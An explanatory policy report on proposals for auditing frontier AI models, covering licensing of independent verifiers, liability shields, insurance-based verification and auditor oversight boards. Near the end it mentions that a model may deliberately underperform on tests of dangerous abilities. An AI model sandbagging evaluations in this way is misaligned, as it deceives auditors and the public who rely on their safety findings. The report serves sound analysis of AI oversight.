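Under the bill's six grounds, the Under Secretary must revoke a licence if an IVO:

- submitted a misleading plan;
- departed from its plan in a way that impairs its work;
- lost its independence from the industry;
- verified models that fall short on safety;
- uses methods that new technology has made obsolete; or
- failed in its other duties.

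An IVO doesn't lose its licence over a model that falls short if it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to write down what they find. SGS left inspectors' findings about Ukrainian forests out of its audit report, and under a rule like this it would have been safer including them. Some IVOs might list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, but vague warnings shouldn't be enough, because the exception applies only if the recommended corrections would have been adequate.

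Proving that a model fell short would be harder. The bill's test is whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If a model speeds up medical research but has a small chance of helping somebody carry out a devastating cyberattack, competent experts could disagree about both the benefits and the chance of an attack. An IVO that always took the most optimistic reasonable view would be difficult to fault. Fishery certifiers had the same protection when adjudicators asked only whether their scores were reasonable.

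Compulsory revocation may also be too severe to use often. With three IVOs in the market, closing one would force its clients to find a replacement and give the other two more work than they could handle. An official could avoid that by declining to make the finding. The accreditor for forest certification usually had milder options, such as barring a certifier from taking new clients. The federal regulations could provide for corrective action, but the bill doesn't mention suspension.

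### Protection from lawsuits

Losing the licence would matter even more because the bill shields IVOs from most lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk materialises, victims can't sue the IVO that assessed the model, provided it had a licence at the time. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries, not property losses, that the IVO caused through willful misconduct, and the victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Under the bill, an IVO that followed its legal duties and the government's guidance has not committed willful misconduct.

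Without immunity, competent audit firms might stay out of the market, because a single incident could cause billions of dollars in damage, far more than a firm could pay. The developer does not get this immunity.

The drawback is that a careless IVO has little to fear from its victims. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything, but it sets fines only for developers, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. Deterring a lenient IVO therefore depends mostly on whether the Under Secretary is willing to revoke its licence and whether the office has enough staff to notice the leniency.

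### If the office had too few staff

The USDA's organic program once left complaints unresolved for years because it was understaffed and had no proper way to track them. With the same problems, California's registry would keep issuing registration numbers while reports of misconduct piled up, because the law lets the agency investigate them but sets no deadline. Designation under SB 813 could become a paperwork check, since the bill doesn't require visits.

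The starting date would matter most in the federal bill, because the duty to hire an IVO begins no earlier than one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take a client. If the Under Secretary's office had too few staff to process applications, the shortage would delay the whole system, perhaps indefinitely. The EU has the opposite problem, since its duties can begin before any notified bodies exist. The American rule is easier on developers, but it gives any company that dislikes the assessments a reason to lobby against the office's budget. The bill lets the government charge large developers fees to cover the cost of listing them, but not the cost of licensing IVOs.

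Other parts of the bill would still work even if the office in Washington were weak. Developers would have to publish redacted reports, so journalists and researchers could find problems that officials had missed. State attorneys general could request the IVOs' reports and sue developers for breaking the rules. In the organic program, by contrast, cases could stall because one office had to act on them.

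The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would need few civil servants, since an IVO would do the work. But the bill sets no minimum number of these checks and doesn't require a different IVO to carry them out. Gujarat's regulator planned to have experts recheck auditors' work but never did. A requirement that another IVO repeat a random tenth of all assessments every year would be harder to neglect without anyone noticing.

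The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. That would reveal a shortage of IVOs early. But the bill doesn't require it to examine whether the Under Secretary reads the IVOs' reports or acts on them. USDA's Inspector General found the neglected cases by looking at the program's records, and Congress could require the same kind of review here by adding a sentence to the bill.

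### Arguments over starting now

The Business Software Alliance calls California's system for IVOs premature. It says the state should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification, then rely on international standards and existing accreditation. It notes that SB 813 requires no minimum experience, no record of similar work and no independent validation of an IVO's methods. This is a fair description of the law, though the agency can still add such requirements to its criteria.

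The argument about timing is weaker. The EU decided years ago which systems need assessment, and it still has too few approved bodies to assess them. If California waits until it has a duty to enforce, it may face the same shortage. Existing accreditation also does not guarantee good supervision, as the Grenfell Tower inquiry found in Britain. The alliance's members include Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems the audits could cover, and the accounting group EY. The alliance prefers risk management programs and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves, instead of audits.

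Business groups made similar objections to the registry in 2025. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, the state's Chamber of Commerce and others warned of inconsistent audits in a field without accepted methods or enough qualified people. The bill author's office compared AI audits to financial ones, which reduce risk for investors.

Some of the industry supports the federal bill, including OpenAI, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The office of Rep. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, published statements arguing that its spending thresholds spare smaller companies and that it would replace a patchwork of state rules. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent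 verification and records made at the time of each decision. A safety group had earlier complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What the federal bill would do to state laws

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill introduced in July has no such time limit and would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about outside audits of catastrophic risk.

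Illinois's annual audit requirement would probably be the first to go, since it is that kind of obligation. SB 813 has a better chance of surviving because it doesn't require developers to do anything. The registry regulates auditors, not developers, and covers audits under many kinds of state law, so most of it would probably survive.

Six members of the House, three from each party, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and lists no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current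 Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

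## Proposals for keeping AI auditors independent

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among competing government-licensed verifiers. The idea that competition can improve such oversight comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who now works for the AI developer Anthropic. Critics would rather have insurers hire the auditors or an independent body assign them.

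### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes the later version, in which a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators develop their own ways of achieving it and apply for a licence. Every company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. Besides auditing their clients, these regulators could write rules for them and fine them.

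Hadfield and Clark argue that governments are poor at inventing the technology needed to oversee AI. A private market would attract engineers and investors to build better tests, while elected governments would still decide what counts as safe enough. Private regulators would lose their licences if they missed the government's target, so they would compete on price and convenience, not on how safe they make their clients.

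This works only under certain conditions:

- The government can measure whether each regulator's clients meet the target.
- It is willing to suspend or revoke licences.
- There are enough clients to support several regulators, and no regulator dominates.
- Clients can switch easily.
- Regulators do not collude.

Officials can count car crashes, but rare catastrophes are much harder to measure. Suppose a good regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, while a lax one lets it rise to 2 in 1,000. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is 99% under the good regulator and 98% under the lax one, so their records will almost certainly look the same.

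One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is testing whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. There is no accident rate to measure, so a group of experts would judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" in a model's safety. The government would then be judging the regulator's methods, much as an accreditor does, and would lose the advantage of measuring results.

Easy switching also has a drawback, because a client can leave a strict regulator as easily as an expensive one. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary version in which companies would seek a certificate from an independent verification organization to attract customers and perhaps to gain protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 once included protection from lawsuits. The law that Newsom signed does not, though OpenAI still supported the law, according to Xinhua's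 *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Fathom says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it relies on philanthropists and takes no money from AI developers.

Fathom's example of a trusted private certifier is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products such as smoke alarms. Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that people who buy such products want them to be safe because they would be the ones harmed. An AI system that carries out a cyberattack may instead harm strangers, so its buyers have less reason to insist on a strict verifier.

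Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, also doubts that licensing would solve the problem. Officials would need enough expertise to overrule the verifiers, and a government with that expertise would have less reason to use private verifiers. Hadfield and Clark argue that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have an incentive to expose rivals who cheat. This argument is good for a large market such as hiring software but weaker for the most advanced models, because only a few companies develop them.

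Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments may neglect their oversight role. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which had protection from liability and no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis. The FRONTIER Act would require supervision of independent verification organizations (IVOs) but would also protect them from most lawsuits.

### When thorough checking pays

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, a regulator can be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs one unit more and gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax regulator catches none. A company either always acts safely, always cuts corners, or cuts corners only when it sees that its regulator is lax. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers.

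The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Alternatively, it can use what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, which pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's average profit is:

| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant incentive: thorough regulator | Vigilant incentive: lax regulator |
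|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties had almost no effect in the simulations, although they look efficient because the government pays only for results. Once companies see that a regulator is thorough, they behave safely, and the regulator has nobody left to catch. It then earns nothing from the better tests it paid for, so regulators stop investing and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

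The vigilant incentive rewards a regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough. It can still fail if companies are always safe, because a lax regulator then misses nothing and earns more than a thorough one, so some regulators become complacent. Thorough regulators also lose money if companies behave unsafely regardless. In the simulations, many but not all regulators became thorough where it mattered.

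Bova and colleagues also modelled a government that regulates companies directly and is as good as the market at catching unsafe behaviour. It deterred more of that behaviour than the market did, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough for society to prefer speed. They count avoiding this slowdown as an advantage of the market. The advantage shrinks when much of the harm falls on outsiders, as it would in a catastrophe, because excessive caution then matters less.

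The model does not test auditor shopping, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies look for a lenient regulator. Bova and colleagues expect that, in a real market, companies would pay more to regulators they believed would judge them favourably. The vigilant incentive also depends on the government discovering what a regulator missed. In Gujarat, engineering colleges could find what auditors missed by repeating pollution measurements. For AI, the government would need its own testers or a second auditor with the same access as the first.

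### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask how much an auditor needs to see before anyone should trust its conclusions. Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. The paper defines four levels:

| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system, usually for a few weeks, and relies heavily on the company's statements | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
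| 2 | Gathers its own evidence over several months and checks that the tested system is the one in use | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitors the whole company for years | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Adds several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

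Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all developers of frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The levels would help a buyer judge how much a favourable report is worth. Without them, a company could call both a three-week test and a long investigation an independent audit. But the rules on independence also vary by level, and only from level 3 must someone other than the client fund the audit. A developer could therefore still pay its own auditor at levels 1 and 2, the only levels feasible when the paper appeared. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, but they did not choose one.

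Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the client and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. People who move between developers and auditors should observe a waiting period. An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its income. Other fields limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay below 15%, a firm with equally large clients would need at least seven, which may be impossible if it audits only frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could take on other work.

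Independent experts are also hard to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that outside organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI, and Fortune (2026) notes that most of the expertise is inside the developers. Many experts own shares in a developer, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly.

The paper's solution is to let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. For example, a former engineer could check whether a developer's training records are complete, while a lead auditor with no stake in the company decides the audit's conclusions. The lead auditor could still be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved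 results in financial auditing. Signing makes lead auditors accountable, but it doesn't help them notice that a specialist has played down a problem. The paper's plan to train academic researchers as auditors would do more to address the underlying shortage of auditors.

Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in more auditing because their organisations assess or insure AI. AVERI's funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* objects that AVERI's blueprint therefore leaves open who will do them and on what basis.

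### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers do the verifying. An insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, but it would have to pay claims if those experts were too lenient. The insurer could also charge more for a risky release, or refuse to cover it until the developer had fixed a fault. Officials would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay.

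Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it started in 1894 because they lost money when buildings burned and needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood benefits more from a fire-resistant house than the homeowner does, because the house also protects the ones around it.

Rare catastrophes are a serious problem for this plan. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The average cost to society is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its average loss is only $10 million a year, and its premium would reflect about a hundredth of the cost to society.

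Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor for such extreme risks. The proposal therefore keeps public oversight for those risks, requires insurers to disclose their assessments, and makes them liable for false ones. Weil argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing AI agents during tests, also make catastrophes less likely.

Several proposals aim to cover larger losses. All frontier developers could share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory insurance programme with a risk-based fee for every large training run. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up the money in advance and can lose it if a defined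 disaster happens. Each would make more money available, but someone would still have to estimate the risk to set the fee or price the bond.

Insurers are already hesitant about much smaller AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that many companies build on the same models, so a single fault could cause failures across several industries. An insurer would then face many claims at once.

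Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and that they can charge more when they have little evidence. This shows that insurers may be willing to set a price, but not that they will set it accurately. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security. Insurers may therefore need reliable AI auditors before they can do the job Weil proposes.

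Developers could also shop for insurers, especially since Weil expects them to renew their policies every year. An insurer that charges too little for common losses will soon lose money. But if a loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, a careless insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its low premiums would attract clients from more careful rivals. Another insurer might offer a cheap policy by excluding the risks that are hardest to assess.

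Weil would limit this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover and developers to bear part of each loss. The government would also have to specify which harms a policy must cover. To set these rules, officials would need to know how large the losses could be, which would take more AI expertise than Weil suggests.

### An oversight board and a common fund

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An AI version would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than the civil service, but a government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and be able to fine them or revoke their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor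 repeat an audit with the same access. That would be a much stronger check than the witness assessments that ordinary accreditors use, because the first auditor would not know during its work that another would repeat it.

A board like this could be captured or understaffed, as other overseers have been. Brundage and colleagues would give it several sources of funding, reserve many of its seats for people outside the AI and auditing industries, and let more than one government appoint and remove members. Those outsiders may still depend on the industry for technical advice. Publishing decisions would make leniency easier to spot, and the non-profit Partnership on AI recommends that bodies overseeing AI auditors publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. They would need to give more detail than ANAB, which explained several suspensions with only the word "voluntary".

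Under the accounting board, companies still choose their own auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) would take that choice away from AI developers. Developers would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An assessor could then give a developer bad news without losing income. Each leading company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs around $1 million, so even the smallest of those contributions would pay for about ten audits a year, and money should not be the main obstacle.

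The fund's weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, so a large contributor could threaten to leave if it disliked the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money and that an independent non-profit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Independent management would protect individual decisions but wouldn't stop a company from leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and Brundage and colleagues mention industry-wide levies as one option. They also warn that there is little evidence on how well alternatives to payment by the client work. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging, but it tested central payment only in combination with random assignment and repeat measurements.

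Koivula and Tlaie also propose replacing a company's assessors after a set period, so that the assessors don't become dependent on the company. Such rotation conflicts with the highest assurance levels, for which auditors need years of access to understand a company. Since level 3 already involves several auditors, a board could replace one at a time and let the newcomer learn from the others.

### Few clients, secret systems and unsettled tests

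A developer would keep some power over its auditor even if someone else paid for the audit. Developers now take part in most outside assessments voluntarily, and they decide who gets early access to their next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor may soften its findings to keep that access, even if a charity pays for its work. They recommend standard contracts and quick mediation of disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. These rules would work best if the law gave auditors a right of access, because a company can decline to sign a voluntary contract.

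Secrecy also keeps out the kind of outsiders who uncovered many failures in other industries. Neighbours in Victoria could walk through a plantation and find rare ferns, but outsiders can't inspect an unreleased model. An oversight board with access to unredacted reports and protected channels for whistleblowers could partly make up for this. Secure computing environments may also let auditors test a model without copying it. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have so far tried one such method only on small systems not in commercial use.

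AI systems can change within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor smaller changes continuously. A certificate would lapse when its assumptions no longer held. For instance, if an auditor approved a model on condition that a filter blocks requests for help with weapons, the certificate would lapse if the developer removed the filter. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. If developers decide that for themselves, they can avoid an audit by calling a major change routine.

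The tests are also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues write that there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. A model may also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which could lead two honest auditors to make the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions and criteria before they see the results, to make it harder for clients to negotiate the criteria afterwards. They also recommend measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Until auditors agree fairly often, penalizing them for missing problems, as in Bova and colleagues' model, would sometimes punish competent ones.
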